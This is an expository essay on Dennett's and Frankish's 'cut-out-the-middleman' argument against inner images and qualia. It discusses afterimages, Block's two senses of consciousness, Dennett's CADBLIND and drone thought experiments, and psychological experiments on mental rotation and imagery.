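# The cut-out-the-middleman argument: could functional effects alone replace the inner image or quale?

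## What are inner images and qualia, and what are they supposed to do?

The cut-out-the-middleman argument in the philosophy of mind concerns a common picture of what happens when a person sees or feels something. On that picture, the senses first produce an inner item, a mental image or a felt quality, and the person then reacts to it by judging, remembering and speaking. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish ask whether the brain could produce all those reactions directly, without the inner item, and whether anyone would notice if it did. Assessing this proposal requires knowing what the item is, and philosophers have meant at least two quite different things by it.

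### The assumed chain

When you look at a ripe tomato, light from its skin excites the cones, the cells in your retina that serve colour vision. Other cells compare the outputs of different kinds of cone, and the signals travel through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the visual cortex. Nobody disputes this, but most people would add that somewhere along the way the redness appears to you, as an image or a feeling of red, and that this makes you think "that's red", perhaps feel hungry, remember the colour afterwards, and name it if someone asks. The chain therefore has four links: light, early processing, the image or feeling (the middleman), and everything that seeing normally brings about (the downstream effects).

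Scientists write in much the same way. Witzel (2025), in *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages*, traces the colour signal from the cones up to "higher cortical areas that produce the subjective experience of colour". This could mean only that activity in those areas is the experience. Taken literally, it means that the activity produces the experience as something further, which would then need effects of its own. Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, calls the literal version a "qualia show", in which the brain assembles what the senses have gathered and presents it to the person in mental colours, sounds and smells. Dennett calls the place where the show happens the Cartesian theatre, after René Descartes, who thought that the contents of his own mind were the one thing he could not doubt.

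In 1989 the psychologist Daniel Schacter proposed a model of this chain, which the philosopher Ned Block (1994) uses for discussion, without endorsing it, in *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*. The model's diagram shows specialised modules for faces, words, spatial layout and so on, and an executive system that controls reasoning, reporting and deliberate action. Information from the modules ordinarily has to pass through a box labelled "phenomenal consciousness" to reach the executive system.

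### A red stripe that is nowhere

Afterimages test this picture better than the tomato does, because there is no red thing in front of you to account for your judgement. One example uses an American flag with cyan stripes in place of the red ones, black in place of white, and yellow behind the stars in place of blue. *Bird in a cage*, a web page from the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, tells readers to look at such a flag for about 15 seconds and then at a white space, where a ghostly flag appears in its proper colours. Illusions Index's *Negative Afterimages* recommends 30 seconds to a minute, with the eyes on the bottom right corner of the yellow rectangle. The afterimage can be surprisingly definite. Dennett, who has made the flag a standard example, remarks in *It still seems that qualia exist* (2015) that the lowest of the short red stripes crosses the small cross in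 the middle of his figure.

The human eye has three kinds of cone, most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. Cyan light mainly stimulates the medium and short kinds, and staring at it makes them less responsive. When white light then reaches the eye, the long-wavelength cones dominate the signal, much as they would if you were looking at something red. Witzel measured the colours of these afterimages. In one set of experiments, 31 and then 52 participants stared at a coloured disc and picked the best match to the afterimage from nine comparison colours. In another, ten observers adjusted a patch until it matched the afterimages of 72 different colours. The matches departed from the exact opposites of the original colours in the way that a model of cone adaptation predicts (across the 72 colours, predicted and measured departures had a correlation of 0.88). Witzel concludes that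 cone adaptation is enough to explain the colours. The cortex may still contribute to other features of afterimages. *The size-distance scaling of real objects and afterimages is equivalent in typical but not reduced visual environments* reports that the perceived size and distance of an afterimage vary with the surroundings, although the affected patch of retina stays the same size, and takes this as evidence for a cortical contribution.

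Neither finding shows where the red stripe is. The printed stripe was cyan and the wall is white. The brain contains nothing red of the right shape either. Neurons signal in trains of electrical spikes, and Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, points out that the spike patterns that represent colours are not themselves coloured. Yet you are not lying or guessing when you report the stripe. You could match its colour to a paint sample, as Witzel's participants in effect did.

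It is very tempting to reason that if something seems red, then something must be red. According to a book review in Inference, this step leads to the classical theory of sense-data or qualia. Sense-data, which were popular with early twentieth-century philosophers, were private objects that really had whatever colours and shapes things appeared to have. Anyone who takes the step and finds nothing red on the wall has to look for the red thing in the mind.

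### Images and qualia

An inner image would be a picture-like vehicle, something in the mind or brain that carries information about a stripe, for example, by being like a stripe in some respect. Dennett explains "picture-like" using a distinction between iconic and symbolic representation, which he borrows from a correspondent, Richard Power. The Mona Lisa is iconic because its medium, a painting in the Louvre, shares some features with its content, the Italian woman who sat for it. Oval, partly brown patches of paint stand for her oval brown eyes. The sentence "she has brown eyes" is symbolic because it is about the same woman but shares none of those features with her.

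The likeness could be partial. A long, thin band of active neurons would have roughly the stripe's shape but not its colour. Shape is much easier to find inside a skull than colour, which is one reason people who want the redness itself to be somewhere tend to posit a quale instead of an inner image.

A quale (plural "qualia") is a property, whereas an image is a thing. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, introduces the word with the example of a glass of milk at sunset. The particular way the milk looks to you is the quale of your visual experience, and the way it tastes is another quale. In the flag example, the quale is the way the stripe's red looks to you, taken as a property of your experience and not of the wall. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, prefers the term "phenomenal properties" for qualities that we can find by introspection (attention to our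 own mental states) and that determine what an experience is like. He uses "experience" more neutrally, for whatever states the sensory systems directly deliver, so that people who disagree about qualia can agree that there are experiences.

Dennett also lists four features that philosophers have traditionally ascribed to qualia:

- They are ineffable: no description will fully convey the red of the stripe to someone who has never seen red.
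- They are intrinsic: the red belongs to the experience on its own account, whatever caused the experience and whatever follows from it.
- They are private: no outside test reaches them, and nobody can compare your red with mine.
- They are directly apprehensible: you know the red without inference or instruments. Philosophers often call this relation acquaintance, and mean by it an awareness of one's experience that does not depend on a representation which could be false.

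Many people who believe in qualia would reject at least one feature on that list. Sydney Shoemaker offered a milder definition, on which qualia are the properties that make experiences resemble and differ from one another "qualitatively". Dennett suspects that nobody can say what "qualitatively" means here without bringing the four features back in. The argument can be stated without settling that dispute, because it needs only the minimal idea of a felt quality that the experience itself has. The second feature on the list is still relevant, because if a quale is what it is regardless of its effects, we can at least ask what would happen if the effects stayed and the quale disappeared.

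You can use Dennett's wine-tasting machine to check whether you have the idea of qualia. Someone pours in a sample, and the machine analyses its chemistry and prints a verdict in fluent wine-critic's prose. Its verdicts are more accurate and consistent than those of human tasters. If you think the machine would still lack something you have when you taste the wine, however good its verdicts became, you believe in qualia in the sense that Dennett attacks.

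Inner images and qualia could each exist without the other. A photograph in a drawer is a picture but feels like nothing, and a picture-like pattern of brain activity might feel like nothing too. The smell of coffee has a felt quality if anything does, but it doesn't obviously involve a picture. One could even believe that the felt red of the stripe is real while the brain encodes the stripe in something more like a list of numbers. So evidence against inner pictures is not yet evidence against qualia, and someone who rejects qualia can still accept inner pictures.

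Inner images and qualia are both supposed to do two jobs. The first is to cause our judgements and reactions. Dennett puts this thought as a question: must there not be a red stripe somewhere to cause my conviction that I am seeing one? Qualia also seem to give sensations their effect on us, as when a pain makes us pull away or a taste makes us want more. The second job is to explain our authority about how things seem to us. As Frankish observes, other people can convince you that a dress is not really yellow, but not that it does not seem yellow to you. The traditional explanation is that you are acquainted with a quale that really is yellow. The quale would then make your judgement true, which is different from causing it. A blow to the head, for example, can make you see stars without being anything like a star.

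### Functional role and two senses of "conscious"

The causal part of the work is called the state's functional role, which is its pattern of causal relations: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. In the flag case, tired cones and a white wall cause the state. The state in turn disposes you to judge that there is a red stripe, to think of America, to pick a red paint sample over a green one, and to say "red" when asked. Quite different things can fill the same role. Block mentions a hydraulic computer and an electrical one with the same organisation, though only the hydraulic one runs on water.

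Block separates two things that people call "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state. He admits that he cannot define it without going in a circle, and says that the best one can do is point to examples such as seeing, hearing, smelling and being in pain. He defines a state as access-conscious if its content is poised for use in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. As Stoljar explains in *In Praise of Poise*, Block uses "poised" to mean a kind of disposition, so the content need not be in use at the moment. Speech is the least important of the three uses, since Block wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

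Your experience of the flag would ordinarily be both access conscious and phenomenally conscious. It is access conscious because you can use the information that there is a red stripe to infer that the flag is American and to tell someone where the stripe meets the cross. There is also something it is like for you to see the red, which makes the experience phenomenally conscious. Access consciousness is functional by definition, but Block takes phenomenal properties to be distinct from every functional property. He acknowledges that this claim is controversial, and he leaves open that science may one day show that the nature of phenomenal properties has something to do with information processing. Other philosophers go further and describe zombies, imaginary duplicates of people in whom every functional role is filled but nothing feels like anything.

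Blindsight shows why Block distinguishes experience from access. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet when pressed to guess, they can reliably tell, for instance, whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. They do not use this information in deliberate action or reasoning. Because consciousness and rational use are missing together, many writers have concluded that consciousness makes information usable. But these patients lack access to the stimulus as well as experience of it, and access obviously makes information usable. According to Block, the writers credited this function of access to experience without argument. He allows that the missing experience might be what deprives the patients of access, but says that this would have to be shown. The middleman picture probably owes some of its appeal to the same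 confusion, because if "it became conscious" already means "it became available for report", then becoming conscious trivially explains the report.

Block's distinction is still disputed. In 2025 Liad Mudrik and colleagues called it conceptually confused because, they argued, Block had treated two necessary conditions for consciousness as two types of it. Ian Phillips replied in 2026, in *In defense of a distinction*, that one can restate everything Block says in terms of conditions, and that it is still an open question whether a state could meet one condition without the other. Either wording is adequate for the purposes of this report.

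### Having a property and representing one

A thing *has* a property when the property is true of it, and *represents* a property when it carries information, or misinformation, that something has that property. For example, the word "red" in a newspaper represents red but is printed in black, and a disc with a film of a sunset on it is not orange. Representations can be false, or about things that do not exist.

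This distinction applies to the flag twice. Your visual state represents a red stripe on the wall, and it can do so without being red or stripe-shaped. When you turn your attention inwards, your introspection represents that visual state as having a certain felt redness. The state might have that quality, or the introspective representation might be false. If it is false, the state instead has what Frankish calls a "quasi-phenomenal" property, which is a physical property that has nothing felt about it but that introspection typically misrepresents as felt.

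The two applications are easy to confuse. Someone can reject the inner picture and still believe in the quale. They may accept that seeming to see a red stripe requires no red stripe, in the world or in the head, but insist that the seeming has a felt quality.

Phenomenal realists hold that experiences really have felt qualities, and that a theory of consciousness has to explain them. Radical realists, among them dualists, think explaining them will require a major revision of science, while conservative realists expect to explain them using the physical resources of present-day cognitive science or something close to it.

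Illusionists hold that experiences have no felt qualities and that introspection misrepresents them as having some. They accept that people see things and are in pain, and that a red stripe seems to be there after someone stares at the flag. Frankish uses the term "weak illusionism" for the view that qualia exist but we are wrong to believe they are private or ineffable. He says this view could just as well be called weak realism.

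## How does the argument for cutting out the middleman run?

Dennett's case against the inner image and the quale resembles a common way of simplifying a machine. When one part displays information for another part to read, an engineer can often connect the two with a cable and remove the display. If the redness in the flag's afterimage is there so that you can judge, remember and talk about it, perhaps a brain could get from early visual processing to judging, remembering and talking without producing anything red, and perhaps yours does.

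"Cutting out the middleman" is used here only to describe the argument, and Dennett's own word is "intermediary". In *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, Dennett (2015) recalls Scrooge telling Marley's ghost that it may be an undigested bit of beef or a blot of mustard. Dennett says many people would insist on a ghost-shaped intermediary between the mustard and Scrooge's belief in Marley. Dennett thinks Scrooge might be talking to the real cause of his condition, and that this account leaves out nothing Marley-shaped.

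### Four premises and three conclusions

Put in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Early visual processing produces signals that carry information about what is in front of the eyes.
2. A middleman, if there is one, contributes to the downstream effects only by taking up some of this information and passing it on in another form.
3. If one process turns the early signals into a middleman, and another turns the middleman into downstream effects, then some other process could produce the same effects from the same signals without making a middleman.
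4. The downstream effects include everything a person judges, remembers and says about the middleman itself, such as the conviction that there is a red stripe.

So a system could react to the flag exactly as you do, and be just as sure of the stripe, with no inner image and no quale. From here people go on to make claims of very different strength:

- The effects do not require a middleman.
- We have no middleman.
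- There is no difference between having a middleman and seeming to have one.

The four premises support only the claim that the effects do not require a middleman, which could still exist. To conclude that there is no middleman, the argument also needs the premise that we have no other reason to believe in one, or that the brain has no room for one. Dennett adds both, and Closer to Truth's *Dennett’s Illusionism* quotes him as saying, "There are no qualia."

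Dennett's 2016 paper "Illusionism as the Obvious Default Theory of Consciousness" is about the burden of proof. According to Frankish's *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Dennett argues that researchers should thoroughly explore the mundane possibility that qualia are an illusion before turning to exotic theories, especially those that make few or no testable predictions. Opponents will complain that the illusionist has denied the very thing that needed explaining, rather than explaining it more simply. Frankish replies that this begs the question, because the dispute is about whether there are real felt qualities to explain or only the illusion of them. The reply is fair, but it gives us a reason to try the illusionist theory first, which is weaker than a reason to believe it.

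It is harder to find Dennett himself saying that having a quale and seeming to have one are the same. He comes close when he discusses the cuteness of babies. You expect to see the baby in the crib, and you also expect to feel the urge to cuddle it. He says that experiencing the baby as cute just is generating such expectations and having them confirmed, and that any further process that "projected" cuteness onto the baby would be redundant. He then argues that a similar account will work for colours. The blogger Richard Carrier reads the 2016 paper as claiming generally that believing you are experiencing qualia is no different from experiencing them.

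This is hard to reconcile with the claim that there are no qualia. It seems to you that the stripe has a felt redness, so if seeming to have a quale is all it takes to have one, you have one. Carrier accepts this. He says that qualia exist as illusions, but that a further ingredient, which he calls "pqualia", does not. Illusionists prefer to say that qualia do not exist and only seem to. The philosopher Amber Ross, whom Frankish quotes with approval, counts a view as non-realist if it says that your beliefs about your experience help to determine what it is like. Frankish adds that real properties do not come into being just because you think they are there. Carrier and Frankish may disagree about little more than the word "quale". But if a quale is a felt quality that the experience itself has, nobody can consistently hold both that we have no qualia and that seeming to have one is the same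 as having one.

### No second transduction

Dennett's main reason for thinking the brain has no room for a middleman concerns transduction, the conversion of a signal from one physical medium into another. The eyes convert light into trains of spikes, the ears do the same with pressure waves, and the skin and nose with heat and airborne molecules. To put on a show in the Cartesian theatre, the brain would have to turn the spikes back into colours and sounds, as a television turns a signal back into a picture.

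Dennett denies that there is any such second transduction. He points out that muscles respond to nerves, not to colours, so if the brain did convert spike trains into subjective red, it would have to convert the red back into spike trains before you could say anything about it. That would take three transductions where one is enough. Dennett allows that evolution might have built us that way, but he claims it did not. On his account, spike trains interact with one another, and with chemical signals such as hormones, until some of them set off a movement or the release of a hormone.

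Dennett expects resistance and tries to weaken it with a story about film. Stone Age hunter-gatherers would be amazed by a Super-8 film, but if they looked at the frames up close, they would find little blobs of colour and see roughly how it worked. If they were then shown a DVD, they would find no coloured pictures on the disc and might well conclude that it was magic. With a little teaching, they could learn that a pattern of ones and zeros can carry information about colour without being coloured. Dennett thinks people who insist on a medium in the brain for subjective colours and sounds are making the hunter-gatherers' mistake.

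He applies this to a tune running through your head, which seems to have pitch, tempo and the timbre of the instruments. For it to seem that way, he says, something in you has to represent the tune, specify its pitch and timbre, and progress more or less in real time. A sequence of states in the auditory cortex can do all of this without making any sound.

The comparison has an obvious weakness, because the hunter-gatherers saw colours only once the player had put them on a screen. A believer in qualia could say that Dennett leaves this stage out. In 2018 Dennett addressed the difference between a disc and a brain. Engineers design a DVD as a recipe for recreating the original colours because its users take in information through their eyes. The cortical circuits that use colour information have no eyes, and the signals evolved to suit those circuits directly.

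Dennett then concludes that the nervous system has no place for qualia, if we conceive of them as intrinsic properties of its activity rather than properties that the activity represents. This goes beyond the physiology, which shows only that nothing converts spike trains into a further medium. Someone can hold that felt redness is a property of the spike trains themselves, or of some pattern in them, without needing a further medium. He has to rely instead on the claim that we can explain all our reactions without felt redness to answer that view.

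### The drone and the stripe

Dennett supports that claim with the example of a drone that hunts for targets. A safety device keeps the drone from firing on ambulances and field hospitals by checking for red crosses. A video camera turns the scene into streams of bits, thirty frames a second, and the device scans each frame for a cross. Projecting the frames onto a screen first would be silly. The device can determine from the bits whether a cross is present, and Dennett points out that it could not use anything else.

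Dennett says your brain can likewise judge from patterns of spikes in the cortex that there is a red stripe out there. The judgement can then make you say "I seem to see a red stripe", or update an internal inventory of the things around you. A pixel screen would only weigh the drone down, and he thinks qualia would be equally useless to a brain with colour vision: "Whatever they are, qualia are unnecessary and may be jettisoned without loss."

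The representation of the stripe causes the report, though it is easy to slip into treating the unreal stripe itself as a cause. Frankish concedes that he once wrote loosely of non-existent qualia as having effects, and he accepts the philosopher Georges Rey's correction that only the representations have effects.

The drone supports the argument less than Dennett suggests, because it detects crosses but makes no judgments about its own detecting. You judge that there seems to be a red stripe, and you may add that the redness has a quality no words could convey. Dennett had already imagined a system that judges its own states in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He calls it a zimbo, a zombie that monitors its own internal states, its monitoring of them, and so on. If you asked a zimbo how it had solved a problem, it would report having pictured the solution, and on reflection it would find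 that it did not know why it wanted to say so. It would at least unconsciously believe that it was in the states it reported, and so "would think it was conscious, even if it wasn't!" Dennett offers the zimbo tongue in cheek, since he doubts that the idea of a zombie makes sense. But it illustrates the kind of system premise 4 requires, one that produces convictions about its own experience as well as judgments about the world.

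Dennett also thinks that if qualia existed, they would have to be effects of our judgements, not causes of them as is usually supposed. His evidence is an illusion called colour phi. An experimenter flashes a red disc on the left and then a green disc on the right, and the viewer sees a single disc that moves across and turns green on the way. The brain cannot have added the change of colour before it registered the green disc. Dennett's explanation is that the brain registers red, then green, and only then represents the disc as having changed colour in between, without producing a series of images of the change. A representation need not follow the order of the events it is about. If you hear that Tom arrived at the party after Bill did, you learn about Tom first, although Bill arrived earlier.

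Colour phi counts against an inner image that tracks the discs in real time. But the brain could wait a moment, assemble a short film from the two discs and a guess about what came between them, and then show it. The viewer would report the same thing. Dennett's account is simpler, since the brain already has the information it would put into the film, but the illusion alone doesn't rule the film out.

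### A design program for blind engineers

The most detailed version of the argument is also in *Consciousness Explained*. Engineers use computer-aided design (CAD) programs to answer questions about shapes. Suppose a hollow block has a square hole in its front wall and a red X on one of its other faces, and an engineer wants to know whether someone looking through the hole could see the X. A sighted engineer can turn the block around on the screen and watch for a glimpse of red. Dennett asks how we might build a system for a blind engineer, who would put the question in words and receive the answer in Braille or synthetic speech. He calls the system CADBLIND and describes three designs for it.

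The Mark I is an ordinary CAD system, screen included, with a second machine in front of it. The second machine has a television camera pointed at the screen, software that interprets the camera's images, and robot fingers to turn the knobs. The X on the screen is really red, and anybody in the room could see it.

In the Mark II, a cable replaces the screen and the camera. The CAD system uses it to send the bit-map, the array of numbers that would have determined the colour at each point on the screen. If red is number 37, for example, the second machine now searches the area of the hole for a 37. This saves hardware but hardly any computation, because the CAD system still has to work out how every shadow would look, and the second machine still has to analyse the resulting pattern to identify it as a shadow.

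The Mark III avoids much of this duplicated work. The CAD system already has the information that a certain region is in shadow, so it attaches a label to that region. The array then becomes something like a diagram, which shows some spatial properties through its layout and others through labels.

The first redesign, from Mark I to Mark II, removes the redness but keeps the whole picture, now in numbers. The second, from Mark II to Mark III, removes part of the picture. A system can therefore lose all its colour and still work with images, as even the Mark III does to some extent. So the example illustrates doing without real redness better than it illustrates doing without inner images.

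Dennett accepts that making something like an image is often necessary in practice, even when it is not necessary in principle. The shortcut works only if the two machines use the same code. If the second machine cannot use the CAD system's label for a shadow, the CAD system may have to draw the shadow. He compares this to sketching a map for a foreigner because you don't know how to say "turn left at the next traffic light" in his language. Diagrams can also reveal patterns that would be very hard to extract from the same data in another form. Whether human brains use such images is a question for experiments, such as those on mental rotation, in which people compare shapes by turning them "in the mind's eye".

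He also writes that CADBLIND "doesn't by itself prove" that the human brain has no Cartesian theatre. In his view, it shows only that we need not postulate one to explain how people solve problems in the mind's eye. He allows that creatures on some other planet might have glowing dots in their heads and an inner eye to look at them.

### The general form

The screen, the camera and the cable are all instances of one pattern. Let s be the stimulus, p the early processing, q the step that makes the middleman, and h everything that happens afterwards. The downstream effects are then

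h(q(p(s))).

Now define a single function g that combines the last two steps, so that g(x) = h(q(x)) for every x. It follows at once that

g(p(s)) = h(q(p(s))) for every stimulus s.

A system that computes g directly from p(s) will produce the same effects without ever producing q(p(s)), the middleman. If memory matters, s can stand for the whole history of stimulation.

This is true of any functions, which should make us a little suspicious. A function pairs inputs with outputs but doesn't specify how to get from one to the other. One way to compute g is to carry out q and then h, which brings the middleman back. Premise 3 needs a method that avoids q. There always is one when the number of possible inputs is finite, because a system could look up the right output in a table, but the table may be too big for anything to store.

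A small example, made up for the purpose and not taken from Dennett, shows how this works. A simplified drone divides each picture into a grid of 5 × 5 cells and writes 1 for a red cell and 0 for any other. A red cross in the middle of a white wall comes out as

```
0 0 1 0 0
0 0 1 0 0
1 1 1 1 1
0 0 1 0 0
0 0 1 0 0
```

The middle row and the middle column together contain nine cells, which make up the template. The rule is to answer "cross" if all nine are red and "no cross" otherwise. (It is a crude rule, since it also accepts a solid red wall.)

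In one version of the drone, a screen lights a red lamp for every 1 in the code, a camera records which lamps are lit, and the drone checks the nine template cells in the camera's record. The other version checks the same nine cells in the original code. There are 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 possible grids, and the right answer is "cross" on 65,536 of them. If the screen and camera make no errors, the camera's record is identical to the original code, so the two versions must agree on every grid and we don't need to test each one. The direct version needs only nine checks per grid, not an enormous table.

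Suppose next that the version with the screen adds, "I checked the screen." To match its outputs, the direct version must falsely say the same. So if two systems match in everything they report, they also match in their reports about their own workings, whether or not those reports are true. The direct drone only prints a sentence and believes nothing. But an illusionist thinks you similarly misreport your own workings when you report the felt redness of the stripe.

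Real screens make errors. If the lamp in the centre is broken, the version with the screen will never answer "cross", so the two versions will give different answers on exactly the 65,536 grids that contain one. A broken lamp in a corner doesn't change any answers. If the camera has a one per cent chance of missing any given red lamp, it will miss a full cross about 8.6 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁹). A screen also takes time to light up, which could matter when a drone is about to fire.

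The direct version can copy all of this. It can ignore the centre cell and always answer "no cross", use a random number to decide when to make a mistake, or wait a fraction of a second before it answers. But it cannot light up the room, as the screen does. So whether two systems have the same effects depends on which effects we count, and for seeing we count judgements, memories, emotions, choices, actions and reports.

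### What the outputs leave open

You cannot work out from the drone's verdicts alone whether it has a screen inside, however many you collect. Similarly, if one person calculates (x + 1)² by adding one and then squaring, and another calculates x² + 2x + 1, they will agree on every number, although x + 1 appears only in the first person's working. A process can always include an extra step and then undo it, as a faithful screen and camera do. Your sincere report of a red stripe therefore does not show that your brain produced anything red on the way to it. Nor can we conclude that your brain skips such a step just because a brain could manage without it.

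Dennett, in *Explaining the “Magic” of Consciousness* (2003), gives déjà vu as a psychological example. In one model, which he bases on a conjecture by Janet, visual signals travel to a familiarity detector along two channels, one slightly slower than the other. The faster signal leaves a memory trace. When the slower signal arrives a few milliseconds later, it matches the trace, and the detector indicates that you have seen this before. In another model there is only one channel, and the detector gives a false alarm, perhaps because of fatigue or the death of a neuron. Both models produce the same judgment of familiarity and the same astonishment. Dennett says you could not tell which model is correct from how déjà vu feels, and that someone would have to investigate the machinery in your head.

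Dennett presents this as part of a comparison between the brain and a stage magician. In the legendary Indian Rope Trick, a boy climbs a rope that hangs from nothing and vanishes. The magician climbs after him with a knife, severed limbs fall to the ground, and the boy finally jumps out of a basket unharmed. Prizes for performing the trick, including £10,000 offered in 1875, have gone unclaimed, yet some people sincerely believe they have seen it. Dennett asks whether a magician who created that belief would have performed the trick. The magician might hypnotise the audience and describe the trick to them, bribe people to say they had seen it, or have a studio fake a convincing video for television. Most of us would feel cheated, because we have a rough sense of which steps leading to a belief a magician may interfere with. A brain has no such rules, so it can "cheat" by producing the belief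 that there was a show without putting one on.

Dennett thinks his own brain did this in an art museum in North Carolina. From across the room, Bernardo Bellotto's view of Dresden seemed to show a crowd on a bridge in finely painted clothes. When he came closer, he found only well-placed blobs of paint. He thinks his brain had formed an expectation that the details were there, which he noticed when the blobs didn't match it. He is almost certain that his brain had not painted in the missing arms and hats, but he admits that this is an empirical question he could not settle just by having the experience.

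The hypnotised audience is a better model for the argument than the bribed witnesses, who give the report without the belief, when the argument requires both. But a believer in qualia can accept the hypnosis case, because people under hypnosis might have vivid experiences of a boy on a rope, and the show would then take place in their minds instead of on the stage. So far the comparison shows only that people can believe in a marvellous event that didn't happen, and everyone already accepts the same about the red stripe.

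### From screens to qualia

We know what a screen contributes to a drone because we can examine it separately. It receives a code and emits light, from which a camera recovers the code. A cable can replace the screen because the rest of the drone needs only the code. The argument applies to qualia only if something without any felt quality could contribute everything that a quale contributes to its effects. Premise 2 assumes this, and nothing about screens establishes it.

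Dennett argues for the premise by asking what he calls the hard question: once something has entered consciousness, "And then what happens?" If a quale causes something, a defender of qualia should be able to say what, and we can then ask whether spike trains could cause the same thing. If it causes nothing, it is not a middleman. Some philosophers think that a quale is a certain kind of processing in the brain, in which case it may not be a separate step to remove.

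The reviewer in Inference objects instead to calling consciousness an illusion. He agrees with Dennett that the flag illusion involves no subjective stripes, and he shares Dennett's doubts about the Cartesian theatre. But an illusion occurs when something appears other than it is. He argues that when something appears some way, there is already something it is like, so if consciousness were an illusion, nothing could appear any way at all.

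This objection concerns what belongs on the list of effects. Dennett thinks the stripe's appearing red to you consists of judgements, expectations and dispositions to react, all of which premise 4 covers. The reviewer thinks the appearing is itself felt, and that a system could make every judgement on the list without it. The CAD system doesn't help us choose between these views, because both sides can agree that nothing ever appeared red, or any other way, to the camera.

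## Does the brain produce the effects of seeing by way of inner pictures?

A design program for a blind engineer can answer questions about shapes without a screen, but human brains might still use something like a screen. Psychologists have looked for evidence of this mainly in mental imagery, where people seem to see things that are not in front of them. If picturing something involves an inner image, the image's size and layout should affect how long people take to do a task and what mistakes they make.

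### Turning shapes and crossing islands

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed eight adults pairs of drawings of solid figures built from cubes and asked whether the two figures had the same shape. For matching pairs, people needed about one second if the figures had the same orientation and four to six seconds if their orientations differed by 180 degrees. Between those two points, the time rose linearly with the angle. Participants said they had turned one figure in their minds until it matched the other, and their times are consistent with turning it at a steady speed. The effect is smaller in some later work. In a rotation task in *Varieties of imagery and perception* (2025), people took 2,439 milliseconds on average at 90 degrees and 2,628 at 135.

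Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) compare a mental image to the display that a computer draws on a cathode ray tube from stored data. In their theory, the mind builds the image from more abstract information in long-term memory, and other processes then inspect it. They call the image "quasi-pictorial" because each part of it represents a part of the object, though it isn't an actual picture. The rear of your image of a car, for example, represents the rear of the car. Words don't work this way, since "my" is part of "my car" but doesn't represent part of the car.

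They also take seriously the possibility that the image does nothing, just as the lights on the outside of a computer may flash in step with its calculations without contributing to them. To test this, Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser had people learn to draw a map of an imaginary island with seven objects, such as a hut, a tree and a rock. The 21 distances between the objects were all different. Participants pictured the map, focused on one object and heard a word. If the word named another object on the map, they scanned across to it and pressed a button, and the farther away it was, the longer they took. Other participants also pictured the map and focused on an object, but only had to decide whether the word named something on the map, which they could do without necessarily consulting the image. Distance did not affect how long they took.

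When the experimenters varied the distance and the number of letters in between separately, each added to the time, so people don't take longer over long distances only because they pass more objects on the way. In another experiment, people looked at a schematic face and were told how large to imagine it only after it had gone. Moving from the mouth to the eyes took longer on a larger imagined face. Because people learned the size after they had memorised the face, the way they memorised it cannot explain the difference.

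Size also affected how quickly people found a part of an imagined animal. Claws are more closely associated with cats than heads are, and people who simply had to say whether cats have them were quicker to confirm the claws. People who had to find the part on a mental image were quicker to find the head, which is larger. Kosslyn and colleagues conclude that images take part in the processing. They concede that one could invent a theory without images to fit each result, but say such theories are makeshift and have not predicted anything new.

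### What people know about looking

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thinks these experiments reveal what participants know about the world and very little about how their brains store an image. In *Mental imagery*, Pylyshyn (2002) explains the difference with a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, unless long-short-long-short has come first. Opening the box would not explain this pattern, because the pulses are English words in Morse code. Two short pulses stand for I, one for E, and long-short-long-short for C, so the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". The same box could send words from another language, and the pattern would disappear without any change to the wiring.

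People know that it takes longer to look from one end of an island to the other than from a hut to the tree beside it. According to Pylyshyn, when an experimenter asks them to imagine looking, they use this tacit knowledge to simulate what would happen if they were really looking, including the delay. The control condition in the island experiment doesn't rule this out, since nobody asked those participants to imagine looking across the map.

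Pylyshyn's test is whether an effect changes with what a person believes or wants, which he calls cognitive penetrability. You can imagine a baseball following its usual curve, but also sailing off into the sky or moving between two places without passing through the points in between. So the usual curve is not a fixed feature of your imagery. Geometry seems less flexible, because nobody can picture a four-dimensional block. Pylyshyn suggests this may be because we don't know where its edges and shadows would fall.

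According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mental Imagery*, most defenders of the picture theory, including Kosslyn, accept that imagery is cognitively penetrable, meaning that beliefs and wishes can influence it, and dispute other parts of the argument. This is consistent with their theory, because a painter's beliefs and wishes determine what goes on a canvas and the result is still a picture. But if beliefs and wishes could also produce the times people take to scan a mental image, those times are poor evidence for an inner picture.

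Pylyshyn defends what he calls the null hypothesis, that reasoning with images uses the same kinds of representation as other reasoning and differs only in being about how things look. He admits that in his "heart of hearts" he doesn't believe it, but he complains that nobody has yet spelled out how images are different. He doesn't deny that people have imagery experiences. He thinks that when we seem to examine an image, we are really contemplating the possible scene it is about, and that we can't learn from this what form the brain's representation of the scene takes.

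Timing experiments may be unable to settle the dispute as long as both theories remain flexible. In a commentary on the paper by Kosslyn and colleagues, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argues that a Turing machine, an idealised computer that works on a single string of symbols, could carry out any process that an adequate psychological theory describes. So someone who thinks all mental representation is propositional, or roughly sentence-like, can always restate the picture theory in propositional terms. Johnson-Laird says that no experiment will impress such a theorist until "propositional" has a more definite meaning. The same freedom allows a direct process to copy the output of one with a middleman. More definite theories can still make different predictions, and another commentator proposed one of the most definite.

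### Imagery without arrays

Geoffrey Hinton, in "Imagery without arrays", also a commentary on Kosslyn and colleagues, proposes that the brain uses structural descriptions instead of the picture theory's two-dimensional array of points. A structural description is a network whose nodes stand for objects or their parts, and whose links are labelled with their spatial relations in three dimensions. For a human body, one link might specify how the arm is placed relative to the trunk. Further numbers specify how each part is placed relative to the viewer, which gives the description a point of view. You would need these numbers to fill in an array, but Hinton argues that once you have them you can answer spatial questions directly, so the array is redundant.

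On this account, you rotate an object mentally by changing the numbers for its orientation, without changing the rest of its description. Hinton thinks this explains why people rotate an object in depth as easily as they turn it in the plane of the picture. A flat array would make rotation in depth much harder, because some parts of the object disappear from view and others appear.

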